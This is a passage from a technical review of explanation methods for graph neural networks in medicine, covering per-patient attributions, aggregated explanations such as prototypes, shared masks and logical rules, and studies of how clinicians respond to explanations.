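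It is also a worst-case result. It shows that a user cannot rely on the attribution alone, but not that the attribution misleads for every trained network. The user usually cannot tell whether their own network is one of the bad cases.

The same limit applies to finding spurious features, such as a scanner type the model should ignore, and to recourse, finding a change that would lead to a better prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly. For region B, five runs produced the table of actual scores and fully answered the question. This takes more computation when many features change together, but the answer doesn't depend on a baseline.

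*Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* argues that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, the path from it, or the way of altering the input. The paper recommends reporting these choices with the heat map, because two hospitals could produce different maps for the same patient and model without either making a mistake.

### Nodes without a counterpart

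For some graphs, one patient's explanation can't be applied to another patient because the nodes don't match. The cells in one tissue sample, for example, don't correspond to the cells in another. The same problem arises with brain surfaces, which software represents as meshes of small triangles. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that the number of points in these meshes varies widely, even between meshes of the same person. A high score for point 5,000 in one scan therefore gives no information about point 5,000 in the next. Researchers can align the surfaces first, but the comparison then depends on how well they are aligned.

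An atlas gives brain regions the same names in everyone, but a region's role may differ between people. Some left-handed people process language mainly on the right side of the brain, so the same node can be part of the language network in one patient and not in another.

A GNN can also lose the match internally if it shrinks the graph between layers by merging nodes into clusters. According to *Pooling Regularized Graph Neural Network for fMRI Biomarker Analysis (2020)*, merging loses the connection to the original brain regions, so the clusters are hard to interpret. The paper's own network instead ranks the regions and keeps the highest. Researchers can set penalties in its training to favor selections that suit each individual or selections that agree across a group, so they partly decide how much explanations vary between patients.

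Features are often easier than nodes to compare between patients. If the same proteins were measured in two tumours, researchers can compare the weights in GNNExplainer's feature mask even when they can't compare the cell scores.

### When other patients are the explanation

In a population graph, a patient's explanation consists partly of other people. Tang, Tariq and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph neural networks for improved prediction*, give a detailed example. Their model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Each node is one hospital admission, with features from chest X-rays and health records, and the main dataset has 9,958 admissions of 9,162 people. The strength of an edge depends on how similar two admissions are:

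weight = exp(−distance² / σ²)

The distance measures differences in features such as procedures or demographics, and σ is the standard deviation of all distances. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ. The model keeps only the strongest edges. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a standard risk score in the patients who had one.

Tang and colleagues adapted GNNExplainer to score the features and neighbours of each admission. One correct prediction was for a 39-year-old woman with vascular disease, heart disease and a viral infection, who had spent 34 days in hospital. Her most important neighbour also had vascular and heart disease, so a doctor could find the comparison reasonable.

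The model wrongly predicted that a 70-year-old man with a brain disease would return to hospital after a 19-day stay. His most important neighbour was a cancer patient who also had heart, vascular, intestinal and liver or bile-duct disease. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model followed this neighbour's outcome. However, the network receives only the neighbour's records as input, so the outcome could have influenced it only through training. They also counted deaths as readmissions, so a neighbour marked "readmitted" may have died. They don't report whether removing this neighbour would have changed the prediction.

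*U-GAT (2021)*, a model of COVID-19 outcomes, places each new patient in a small graph with 18 patients from the training data and presents these neighbours' attention scores as insight into the prediction. If the hospital had treated different people the year before, the same patient could have been compared with different neighbours and received a different explanation, and perhaps a different prediction.

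The choice of edges also affects who can appear in an explanation. Bahi describes a common method that multiplies the similarity of two people's scans by their similarity in other respects, such as age or scanning site. If the second similarity is zero, even two people with identical scans have no link, and neither can appear in the other's explanation.

Other people in the graph are more informative when the edges have a direct medical meaning. In Baldassarre and Azizpour's simulated epidemic, the explanation of one person's infection pointed to the contact who infected them. *Characterizing personalized effects of family information on disease risk (2023)* gives each patient a graph of relatives and uses GNNExplainer to score both the relatives and their medical features. If a mother's early heart attack gets a high score, the doctor can ask about it, and it may matter because relatives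 share genes and often habits. A stranger with a similar record provides only a comparison, and showing that record to the patient could breach the stranger's privacy.

Population graphs also create a practical problem, which Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026) call gradient mixing in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. Suppose patients 1 and 2 share a neighbour whose features have a derivative of 2 for patient 1's score and −2 for patient 2's. If the software computes both explanations in one backward pass, it adds the derivatives and gives the neighbour an importance score of 0. Each prediction therefore needs its own pass, so a graph the size of Tang and colleagues' needs nearly 10,000. This problem doesn't arise when every patient has a separate graph.

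Llorente and colleagues divide the graph into c clusters, copy the neighbours that the division cuts off, and explain one node from each cluster at the same time. If the copying adds r edges to the original m, the work falls to about (1 + r/m)/c of what it was. With ten clusters and three copied edges for every original one, the work falls to about 40%. The explanations stay the same if the copies are complete, and each one still covers only one prediction.

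### Questions about many patients

Some questions can't be answered from a single explanation, however faithful it is. Tang and colleagues suspect that their model's false alarm for the 70-year-old man arose partly because few patients in the dataset had mental health disorders. To check this, they would need the error rate for all patients with such disorders. At a threshold that catches 80% of readmissions, the model also flags 40% of the admissions that no readmission followed, or several hundred in the test set. The man's case can suggest a reason for these errors but can't show how many have the same cause.

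If an explanation shows that a model relied on a shortcut, such as the scanner type, for one patient, the developers know they have a problem but not how common it is. If the explanation shows no shortcut, they still don't know whether the model uses one for other patients. Suppose the model takes the shortcut in 5% of patients, and an explainer always reveals it. Someone who checks 20 randomly chosen explanations still has a 36% chance of missing it. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would need to check 59.

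Bias is defined by comparing groups. The explanation of a prediction for one woman may give no weight to her sex, even though the model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. Detecting this requires predictions and outcomes for many people, and explaining it requires combining individual explanations or describing the model as a whole.

### When one patient is the right scope

A general explanation may be less useful for treatment decisions than one for a single patient. Precision medicine aims to fit treatment to the person, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues consider individual biomarkers desirable for planning such targeted care. A group summary of patients 1 and 2 might show that regions A and B both matter, but patient 2's doctor needs to know that B is the unusual region and that A counts slightly against the diagnosis. In the metastasis study by Chereda and colleagues,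 the explanations often involved the same pathways through different genes, which suggests that real patients can differ in this way.

In principle, a doctor could use a general description of the model and a patient's values to explain that patient's prediction. This is easy for the toy model, whose rule fits in one sentence. For a network with thousands of learned weights, any description short enough to read will leave out exceptions, and the patient may be one of them.

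A doctor can also check an individual explanation against the patient's chart. In Tang and colleagues' study, the model failed to predict the readmission of a 41-year-old woman with bacterial pneumonia, and the explanation highlighted her normal laboratory results. If her doctor knew of a risk that those tests don't measure, the doctor would have reason to give the prediction less weight. The average importance of laboratory results across thousands of admissions would not have shown that this prediction relied on them.

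## Can single explanations be combined into an account of the whole model?

Researchers who want to know how a model works in general usually start by combining many individual explanations. The simplest way is to average them. In the toy model, gradient × input gives (6, −2, 2) for patient 1 and (−1, 6, −1) for patient 2, so the mean is (2.5, 2, 0.5). These numbers add up to 5, the two patients' average score. But the mean describes neither patient, because it shows regions A and B both raising the score, whereas in each patient one raises it and the other lowers it. The mean also can't show the model's rule, which compares neighbours, because it has only one number per region.

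### Means, medians and extremes

Suppose a third patient has the values 1, 1 and 3, so region C stands out. Gradient × input gives (2, −2, 6). The mean over the three patients is (2.3, 0.7, 2.3), and the median is (2, −2, 2). Researchers often prefer the median because outliers hardly affect it. Here the outlier is patient 2, the only one whose diagnosis rests on region B, and the negative median for B suggests that this region counts against the disease.

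Etemadyrad, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks*, set negative values in gradient maps of brain scans to zero, then combined the maps by taking each region's mean, maximum or minimum. The maximum picks out regions that mattered to the prediction for at least one patient, and the minimum those that mattered for every patient. For patients 1 and 2, the positive gradients are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0), so the mean is (1, 1, 1), the maximum is (2, 2, 2) and the minimum is (0, 0, 0). Each combined map gives all three regions the same value, although each patient's own map distinguishes between the regions.

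Averages work best when the individual maps are similar, but the average doesn't show whether they are. A mean importance of 0.4 may come from a lead that scores 0.4 in everyone, or from one that scores 0.7 in half the patients and 0.1 in the rest. Publishing the spread of scores with the mean would distinguish these cases.

### Average maps of heart attacks

The ECG study by Maurer and colleagues shows the uses and limits of averaging explanations in clinical data. They trained two networks of the same design. One sorted recordings into five broad diagnostic groups, and the other distinguished between anteroseptal heart attacks (in the front wall and septum), inferior heart attacks (in the lower wall) and healthy people. For each diagnosis, they averaged GNNExplainer's node and edge weights over the correctly classified recordings.

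Unlike the leads, the 400-millisecond pieces of the recording don't correspond from patient to patient, because a recording can start at any point in the heartbeat. The seventh piece may contain the main spike in one patient and the pause between beats in another. The published maps have one value per lead, so they show which leads mattered but not which part of the heartbeat did.

The maps highlighted leads V1 to V3 for anteroseptal heart attacks, and II, III and aVR for inferior ones. They also scored the links between leads. Scores for links between neighbouring chest leads reached 0.46 in anteroseptal cases. In inferior cases, the links between aVR and III, aVR and aVL, and II and III scored above 0.5. The paper's discussion lists aVF instead of aVR for inferior heart attacks, but the results for this dataset emphasise aVR.

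Healthy recordings gave a fairly even map. Maurer and colleagues interpret this as a "holistic view" of an ECG without signs of disease. That may be right, but averaging many maps that each focus on different leads could also produce an even map.

The network trained on broad groups produced different average maps for the same heart attacks, ranking leads III and aVR highest for both anteroseptal and inferior cases. It was trained to recognise a heart attack but not to locate it, so its training did less to encourage separate patterns. For hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, its average map highlighted V5 and V6, which doctors also use for this diagnosis. However, the network recognised only 25% of the 122 hypertrophy cases, so this map averages about 30 recordings.

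Maurer and colleagues then used SHIP, a population study in north-eastern Germany, to test the network that locates heart attacks. SHIP labels anterior heart attacks without specifying whether they involve the septum. Recall is the share of a group that the network classifies correctly.

| Group | Recall in the first dataset | Recall in SHIP | Leads highlighted in SHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anteroseptal or anterior heart attack | 0.90 | 0.69 | V1–V3 |
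| Inferior heart attack | 0.62 | 0.94 | III, aVF, aVR |
| Healthy | 0.85 | 0.32 | Limb leads more than chest leads |

The maps for heart attacks looked much the same in both datasets, even though recall for healthy people fell from 0.85 to 0.32. (The discussion gives 0.24, but only 0.32 fits the paper's total of 425 correctly classified SHIP recordings.) The network therefore misdiagnosed about 163 of the 239 healthy people. Fewer than half of its diagnoses of inferior heart attack were correct, and judging from the numbers, most of the misdiagnosed healthy people received this diagnosis.

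None of these 163 people contributed to any map, because the researchers averaged only over correct cases. The map for healthy people shifted towards the limb leads in SHIP, but it describes only the 76 or so whom the network classified correctly. Maurer and colleagues point to a difference they found between the datasets, which is that the main spike of the heartbeat lasted longer in SHIP recordings. To find out whether this difference caused the errors, they could average the maps of the misdiagnosed healthy people separately and compare them with the maps of real inferior heart attacks. They would also need scores for different parts of the heartbeat.

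Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that consistent maps don't guarantee good performance on new patients, but they take the similarity between datasets as a sign that the network relies on stable, physiologically meaningful features. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that relied on V1 to V3 whenever it predicted an anterior heart attack would have the same average map in any dataset, however often the prediction was wrong.

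### Combining graphs whose nodes don't match

To average explanations of molecules or tissue samples, researchers first have to decide which parts of one explanation match which parts of another. Ying and colleagues proposed a way to do this when they introduced GNNExplainer. It produces a prototype, a typical explanation for a whole class:

1. Average the numbers that the network computed for all nodes in the class, and choose the node closest to this average as the reference.
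2. Run GNNExplainer on the reference and on the other nodes.
3. Align each explanation with the explanation of the reference.
4. Take the median weight of each edge across the aligned explanations.

The alignment step looks for a matrix P that minimises

|PᵀAP − A*| + |PᵀX − X*|

A contains the edge weights of the explanation and X its node features, while A* and X* contain the same quantities for the reference. P gives how strongly each node of the explanation corresponds to each node of the reference. The first term is small when the edges match after alignment, and the second is small when the features match.

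Aligning explanations is closely related to finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly for every large graph. Ying and colleagues use an approximate alignment, which is feasible because the explanations are small. They tried it on sets of ten explanations. The prototype for molecules that cause mutations contained the nitro group, as chemists would expect. They show this in a picture but don't measure how well the prototype represents the class, and they say that the problem needs more research.

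The median creates a problem for diseases with several subtypes. If each weight is 0 or 1, an edge stays in the prototype only if it appears in more than half of the explanations. If a disease had three equally common subtypes whose explanations shared no edges, the prototype would be empty. The result also depends on the choice of reference, and a poor alignment adds errors to those already in GNNExplainer's explanations.

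Counting avoids the need for a reference. Pope and colleagues took every group of connected nodes with a Grad-CAM score above zero and counted how often each such subgraph appeared in the explanations. A common subgraph will appear often even if the network pays it no special attention, so they divided by its total number of occurrences:

highlighted share = times highlighted / times it occurs in the data

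A chemical group that Grad-CAM highlights in 30 of its 40 occurrences scores 0.75, while one that it highlights in 60 of 600 scores 0.10. A group that occurs once and is highlighted would score 1, so Pope and colleagues left out subgraphs with ten or fewer occurrences. They also calculated how often each subgraph occurs in each class, to see whether the highlighted ones are specific to one class.

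In the molecular data, the top subgraphs included groups of three halogen atoms for predicting entry into the brain, amides for predicting whether a molecule blocks an enzyme, and aromatic rings for predicting toxicity. The method needs exact matches, so if Grad-CAM highlights one extra atom, the result counts as a different subgraph. In a tissue graph, where each cell has its own measurements, hardly any two subgraphs would be identical unless researchers first grouped the cells by type.

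When all the explanations come from one shared network, researchers can count how often each node appears across them. *XGDAG* explains a model's prediction for every gene already linked to a disease. From each explanation, it keeps the genes that the model considers likely disease genes, then ranks them by the number of explanations they appear in and by their summed importance. A gene whose protein has many partners is close to many known disease genes in the network, so it is likely to appear in more explanations. A high count may therefore reflect the number of partners rather than a real link to the disease.

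*KG-bench*, a benchmark for finding new uses for existing drugs, pools GNNExplainer's scores by node type and computes 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 random samples of the explained drug-disease pairs. These intervals show how much the ranking of node types depends on which pairs the researchers happened to explain, but not whether GNNExplainer is right. If an explainer overrates well-connected nodes in every case, explaining more cases only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Prototypes, counts and averages have the same limitation, because pooling cancels random errors in the individual explanations but keeps the systematic ones.

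### One mask for a whole dataset

Researchers can also learn a single mask for all patients instead of combining separate masks afterwards. Pfeifer, Saranti and Holzinger did this in GNN-SubNet, which looks for groups of proteins involved in cancer. Every patient has the same protein network, with different measurements at the nodes. GNN-SubNet gives each protein one weight and adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions stay the same for a random sample of patients. It draws a new sample every 50 rounds. It then converts the weights into edge scores and searches for clusters of connected, high-scoring proteins.

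In the toy model, a small individual mask keeps only region A for patient 1 and only region B for patient 2. A shared mask that keeps both regions gives each patient a score of 5, and no other choice of whole regions preserves the two diagnoses better. This mask lists the regions that mattered for at least one patient, but it doesn't show that each diagnosis needs only one of them or that the other region lowers the score.

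*Modified GNN-SubNet*, a bachelor's thesis (Milchi, 2024), tested whether learning one mask for all patients is better than combining masks learned separately for each patient. It compared GNN-SubNet, which learns one mask, with the mean and the median of the separate masks, using kidney cancer data and a network of about 4,780 proteins.

| Method | Fidelity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| One shared mask | 0.856 | 0.043 |
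| Mean of individual masks | 0.861 | 0.019 |
| Median of individual masks | 0.837 | 0.039 |

Fidelity here is the share of trials in which the prediction stayed the same after random noise replaced the features that the mask rated as unimportant. Sparsity ranges from 0, when all proteins have equal weight, to 1, when a single protein has all the weight. The differences in fidelity are small, so neither approach is clearly better. The very low sparsity is a bigger concern, because if nearly all proteins have similar weights, tiny differences decide which ones rank highest.

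In the thesis, Milchi also ran each method ten times, and the top-ranked protein groups varied widely. In one run by its developers, GNN-SubNet had ranked a group of eight genes, including HOXB13 and MEIS1, as the most important. In Milchi's runs, this group never came first with GNN-SubNet and came first once with each of the other two methods. Milchi attributes the variation to the random starting values of the mask and suggests fixing them. That would give the same answer every time, but one that still depended on an arbitrary choice. Reporting how often each protein appears over many runs would be more informative. Some of the variation may also come from retraining the network, which each repetition seems to have included.

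IBGNN applies a shared mask to the connections between brain regions to find those that matter for diagnosing brain disorders. But a mask shared by patients and healthy people can't show which diagnosis a connection supports. *Decoding Functional Networks for Visual Categories via GNNs* (Karmi, Avidan and Riklin Raviv, 2026) addresses this by combining a shared mask with gradients. The data came from eight volunteers who looked at photographs in an MRI scanner, and the network predicted from their brain connectivity whether the photographs showed sports, food or vehicles.

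The mask M has one weight per connection and multiplies the connection's strength before message passing. Training adds the penalty

λ₁ × sum of M + λₑ × sum of M × (1 − M)

The first term favours small masks. Like the entropy penalty in GNNExplainer, the second is zero only when every weight is 0 or 1. Karmi and colleagues train the mask together with the network, so it is a built-in explanation. A connection with a weight of exactly 0 therefore can't have affected any prediction. A connection with a nonzero weight may also have had no effect, because later layers may ignore it.

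To separate the three categories, Karmi and colleagues calculated gradient × input for each connection and category. Visual areas on the underside of the brain mattered for all three. Areas involved in motion and action stood out for sports, and areas linked to taste and reward stood out for food. These results fit earlier research, but the researchers took absolute values, so a connection that counts against "food" looks the same as one that counts for it. They also didn't test whether removing the highlighted connections changed the predictions.

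Each volunteer had a separate network, so each "shared" mask covers only one person's scans. The networks' accuracy ranged from 64% to 87%. The reported correlations between the volunteers' maps are high, which is better evidence of a general pattern than one mask fitted to everyone would be, because each network was trained on a different person's scans. Some of the agreement may still come from connections that are strong in most people, since gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the connection's strength.

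### Generating a typical patient for each class

Another approach is to generate a graph that makes the network as confident as possible in a class. This doesn't use individual explanations, so errors in an individual explainer can't affect the result. XGNN builds the graph step by step, using reinforcement learning to favour steps that raise the probability of the class. GNNInterpreter uses gradients to train a random graph generator until its graphs score highly for the class.

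In the toy model, if values can range from 0 to 3, the highest possible score is 12, for a brain with the values 3, 0 and 3. This pattern shows that the model responds to contrast between neighbours, which the averages hid. But it leaves out patients like patient 2, in whom region B stands out. It is also unlike any of the three patients, and a real brain region is unlikely to have a value of zero.

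Hu, Fan and Li (2026), in *DGPExplainer*, found the same weakness in an experiment. They work with graphs that change over time, such as brain connectivity during a scan, and adapted XGNN and GNNInterpreter to produce sequences of graphs. Their own method starts from real data:

1. Find the time points that matter most to a prediction, and use PGExplainer to extract the important subgraph at each one.
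2. Assign every connected piece to one of a few learned prototypes. Training adjusts the prototypes so that a second model can reproduce the original network's predictions from them.
3. Train a generator on the resulting sequences of prototypes, let it produce several for each class, and keep the one that the network assigns to the class most confidently.

The test data contained sequences of three shapes (a wheel, a house and a grid) hidden in random graphs. The six possible orders of the shapes were divided among four classes. The table gives averages over ten runs.

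| Method | Explanations the network assigns to the right class | Shapes that match the true sequence | Share of the six sequences recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted XGNN | 47% | 14% | 9% |
| Adapted GNNInterpreter | 79% | 28% | 19% |
| DGPExplainer | 93% | 93% | 62% |

For one class, the adapted XGNN produced an empty graph, because the network gave that class its highest probability when it received no edges. An auditor might want to know this, but it doesn't explain how the network classifies real graphs. The original methods may do better on the static graphs they were designed for.

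DGPExplainer avoids unrealistic graphs by building its explanations from pieces of real ones. It relies on PGExplainer to find those pieces, so a piece that PGExplainer misses can't become a prototype. Its last score could not exceed 67%, because the method gives only one explanation per class. One of the four classes contained three different sequences, so the method could recover at most four of the six. A disease with several subtypes would cause the same problem.

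Hu and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of 306 people with autism and 361 without. The network was right 71% of the time, compared with 54% for always predicting "no autism". The explanations show weaker connections around the posterior cingulate cortex and the right angular gyrus in autism, which agrees with earlier studies. However, the paper shows only a short stretch of one sequence per group and does not report scores like those in the table for these explanations.

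### Logical rules

A rule can contain the word "or", so it can describe several ways to reach the same diagnosis. For the toy model, the rule "disease if A, B or C clearly stands out from its neighbours" covers all three patients, which no average or single typical graph does.

GLGExplainer learns rules of this kind from individual explanations. It groups similar explanation subgraphs into prototypes, records which prototypes are present in each person's explanation, and searches for a logical formula that reproduces the network's predictions. Etemadyrad and colleagues applied it to three tasks with brain scans. In the table, P followed by a number stands for a prototype, and the last column gives the share of people for whom the formula and the network agree.

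| Task | Formulas | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, from anatomical connections | Female: P0 or P1 or P2. Male: P3 | 91% |
| Age group, from correlated activity | Old: P0, or P1 and P2 together. Young: P2 or P3 | 81% |
| Autism, from correlated activity | "Typical": P0 and P1. "Control": P2 | 78% |

The formulas are harder to use than their length suggests. Someone with both P1 and P2 fits both the formula for "old" and the one for "young". In the autism task, "typical" and "control" both normally mean people without autism, so at least one label must be wrong. A reader can't tell which formula describes autism. Even with the right labels, the formulas would describe the network incorrectly for 22% of people.

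According to the paper's figures, the formulas also matched the true labels more often than the network did. For autism, for example, the formulas were right in 79% of cases and the network in 74%. This is a fault in an explanation, because a faithful account of a model should reproduce the model's mistakes, though the higher accuracy would be welcome in a diagnostic tool.

GLGExplainer inherits any errors in the individual explanations, which in this study came from gradients. Etemadyrad and colleagues had also trained the network, unusually, to bring its explanations closer to the brain regions and connections that earlier research links to each group. Agreement with that research is therefore partly a result of the training, and is weak evidence of what an ordinary network would learn. GraphTrail, which also produces logical formulas, uses Shapley values to choose its recurring subgraphs,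 so it does not depend on individual masks. The quality of its formula is still limited by the subgraphs available to it.

*LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2025) learns rules directly from patients' diagnoses. The study used scans of the anatomical connections between 84 brain regions in 152 people with Alzheimer's disease and 152 healthy people matched by sex and approximate age. A first model picks out a few important connections. A program, FastLAS, then looks for rules that compare the strength of these connections with thresholds, such as "Alzheimer's if the connection between these two regions is weaker than this value". It balances the length of the rules against the number of people they misclassify.

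In one version, the first model is a graph neural network. GNNExplainer selects ten connections for each person in the training data, and FastLAS receives the four connections selected most often. In the other versions, a decision tree or a random forest selects the connections.

| First model | Accuracy of the first model with all connections | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 68.9% | 63.0% |
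| Random forest | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| Decision tree | 58.6% | 65.7% |

Andrews and colleagues suggest that simple rules can capture most of the graph network's predictive signal. The accuracies don't establish this, because two models can be right about different people. With accuracies of 68.9% for the network and 63.0% for the rules, the two could agree on anywhere from 32% to 94% of people, and the study doesn't report the actual figure. Errors from GNNExplainer also carry over into the rules, since FastLAS can't use a connection that the count leaves out.

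The rules are more convincing as a model in their own right. The best set contained about 23 logical terms, compared with 251 for the decision tree, so a doctor can read all of it. Because the rules themselves make the prediction, no separate explanation is needed that could be unfaithful. They were about three percentage points less accurate than the graph network, although neither model is accurate enough to diagnose Alzheimer's disease.

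The decision-tree version produced the most stable rules. A connection between the left temporal pole and the left hippocampus appeared in the rules for every random seed, and one between the right precuneus and the right superior parietal cortex appeared for about 80% of seeds. This supports a link between these connections and Alzheimer's disease in this group of people, but it isn't evidence about the graph network, which wasn't used to produce those rules. To describe the network, Andrews and colleagues could train FastLAS on the network's predictions instead of the diagnoses, then measure how often the rules match the network's predictions for new patients, including its wrong ones.

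## Do these explanations help clinicians?

A doctor usually sees the explanation of a graph network's prediction as a picture of one patient's graph with some parts highlighted, and has a few minutes to interpret it. Only a few of the studies described so far asked clinicians what they thought of such pictures, and none measured whether the pictures led to better decisions.

### Four explanations of a health record

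In *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026) explained a model that uses primary care records to predict whether someone will need a hip replacement within five years. The nodes are clinical codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and other events, and the edges give the number of days between visits. The network slides filters along the record, and each filter covers several visits at once and responds to a particular pattern. Later layers turn these responses into a risk score.

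The researchers compared four explainers:

- Grad-CAM scores visits and keeps only those that raise the predicted risk.
- Grad-CAM (abs) takes absolute values instead. Visits that lower the risk also appear, but they look the same as visits that raise it.
- Fm-act takes the filters' responses and converts them into a percentage for each visit.
- Edge-act multiplies the filters' weights by the patient's graph and gives a percentage for each edge.

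The fm-act and edge-act methods were each tested with the mean of all filters, the median, and the single filter that best separated patients who had a hip replacement from those who did not ("max"). Both methods show where the filters respond, but because neither uses the network's later layers, they don't show whether that response raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk.

The table gives average scores over 10,486 patient graphs. The training data contained the same number of patients, so the model was probably trained on these records. Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the researchers alter the record. The next column shows how much it changes when they add random noise to the model's weights. Sparsity is the share of visits or edges with no influence, although the researchers define it as the share with some influence and then interpret the scores the other way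 round. They consider higher values better in all three columns.

| Explainer | Sensitivity | Change with noisy weights | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.59 | 4.40 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM (abs) | 5.80 | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Fm-act, mean | 6.05 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
| Fm-act, median | 5.96 | 1.65 | 0.00 |
| Fm-act, max | 6.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Edge-act, mean | 25.00 | 9.82 | 0.53 |
| Edge-act, median | 23.64 | 4.40 | 0.55 |
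| Edge-act, max | 23.78 | 15.89 | 0.51 |

Edge-act scores far better than the other methods, but its sensitivity scores come from a different test. For the other methods, the researchers added a random code to a visit and measured the difference between the original visit and the edited one. For edge-act, they changed an existing code and looked only at the edge leading into it. Edge-act also has an advantage in the second column. Its output is just the filters' weights multiplied by the record, so changing those weights is bound to change the explanation, whether or not the prediction depends on them.

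Hancox and colleagues also used the median version of edge-act to look for connected groups of highlighted codes that recur across patients. They found 13,383 such groups, but 79% appeared only once. The most frequent one in high-risk patients was a non-opioid painkiller followed by an anti-inflammatory drug. This is plausible because people with a worn hip take painkillers, but stopping the tablets wouldn't necessarily lower anyone's risk. The researchers point out that their explanations may highlight features that don't cause hip problems.

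### What seven clinicians thought

Seven clinicians then looked at all four explanations for each of five patients. They chose fm-act as the easiest to interpret in 15 of 35 votes, while Grad-CAM (abs) came last. The paper's example of fm-act uses the "max" version, which hardly changed when the researchers added noise to the model's weights. If the clinicians saw this version too, the explanation they chose most often was the one that depended least on what the model had learned.

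Six of the seven said the graphs helped them understand the model's decision-making at least slightly, although only one said "greatly". The group was less positive about using the graphs to make clinical decisions. Two found them useful for this, three were neutral and two found them somewhat useless.

Clinicians' satisfaction fell as the patient's history got longer, and the two longest records received the worst feedback. This is a serious drawback, because long records are the hardest for a doctor to read unaided. The clinicians found the graphs too crowded for a primary care appointment, and the researchers recommend a short summary of the most influential factors. One clinician couldn't see what high blood pressure had to do with a hip replacement, and the graph could show that the model used the code for high blood pressure but not why.

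The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show whether the graphs would have improved any decision or whether the clinicians understood the model as well as they thought. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas came closer to testing understanding in their study of Alzheimer's disease. They showed 11 specialists explanations for five patients, then asked them to guess what the model would predict for five new ones. The specialists guessed correctly in 35 of 55 cases, or 64%, and they could have got many of these right just by making their own diagnosis. Yet they gave a median rating of 8 out of 10 when asked whether the explanations helped them understand how the system reaches a decision.

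### Checking predictions about drugs

In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help experts judge a graph network's predictions. Their network, TxGNN, uses a graph of about 124,000 drugs, genes, diseases and other medical concepts to predict new uses for existing drugs. An explanation method called GraphMask finds the edges that matter to a prediction, and the software displays them as paths from the disease to the drug. For Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, TxGNN's top suggestion was the acne drug tretinoin. The paths linked the two through the genes ALB and ALDH1A2.

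The researchers first checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model. When they kept only the edges that GraphMask rated important, about 15% of the total, the model's score for ranking true drug uses above false ones fell only from 0.890 to 0.886. With only the other 85% of edges, the score fell to 0.628.

Five physicians, five clinical researchers and two people with experience as pharmacists then judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were accurate. They saw some predictions with the paths and others with only a confidence score. The order of the predictions and which ones came with paths varied between participants.

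| | Confidence score only | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54% | 79% |
| Participants' confidence (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |

This is a large improvement, and 11 of the 12 participants found the predictions and explanations valuable. But someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time. The paths may have helped people tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, or they may only have made people more willing to agree. Separate results for the four inaccurate predictions would help show which, but the published averages combine all 16.

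The paths also contain medical facts that the participants may not have known, so a few facts about the drug, chosen without using the model, might have helped just as much. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and say that a larger one could include a wider range of experts and tasks.

### Trials with other kinds of model

Much more evidence comes from models that read medical images and from language models. None of the trials in this part used a graph network. They can show how clinicians respond to explanations, but the results may not apply exactly to graph networks, because a highlighted area on an X-ray is easier to take in than a graph of a health record.

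In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in the US to judge from written cases and chest X-rays whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, and the researchers randomized whether the predictions came with heat maps, according to The Hospitalist. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

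Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points this rose or fell with each kind of help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps increased the benefit of a good model by 1.5 points but recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to a biased one. The researchers made the bias easy to spot, with heat maps that highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, such as areas of low bone density. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions. Clinicians who miss such an obvious fault on an X-ray may well miss a subtler one among the hundreds of edges in a graph.

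*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and only two of those found a benefit. Most studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers considered only eight to have a low risk of bias.

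The review reports better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. That figure probably overstates how much the explanations helped, because it includes gains that came from the AI's prediction. In one of the 23, neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In the review's only test of heat maps during routine emergency care, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing predictions with Grad-CAM maps.

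Other kinds of explanation did better. Clinicians became more accurate when they saw similar past cases, or evidence both for and against a diagnosis, although the two studies had only 16 and 10 participants. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations work because they make people compare alternatives. This could be a reason to avoid explainers such as excitation backpropagation, which discard negative contributions.

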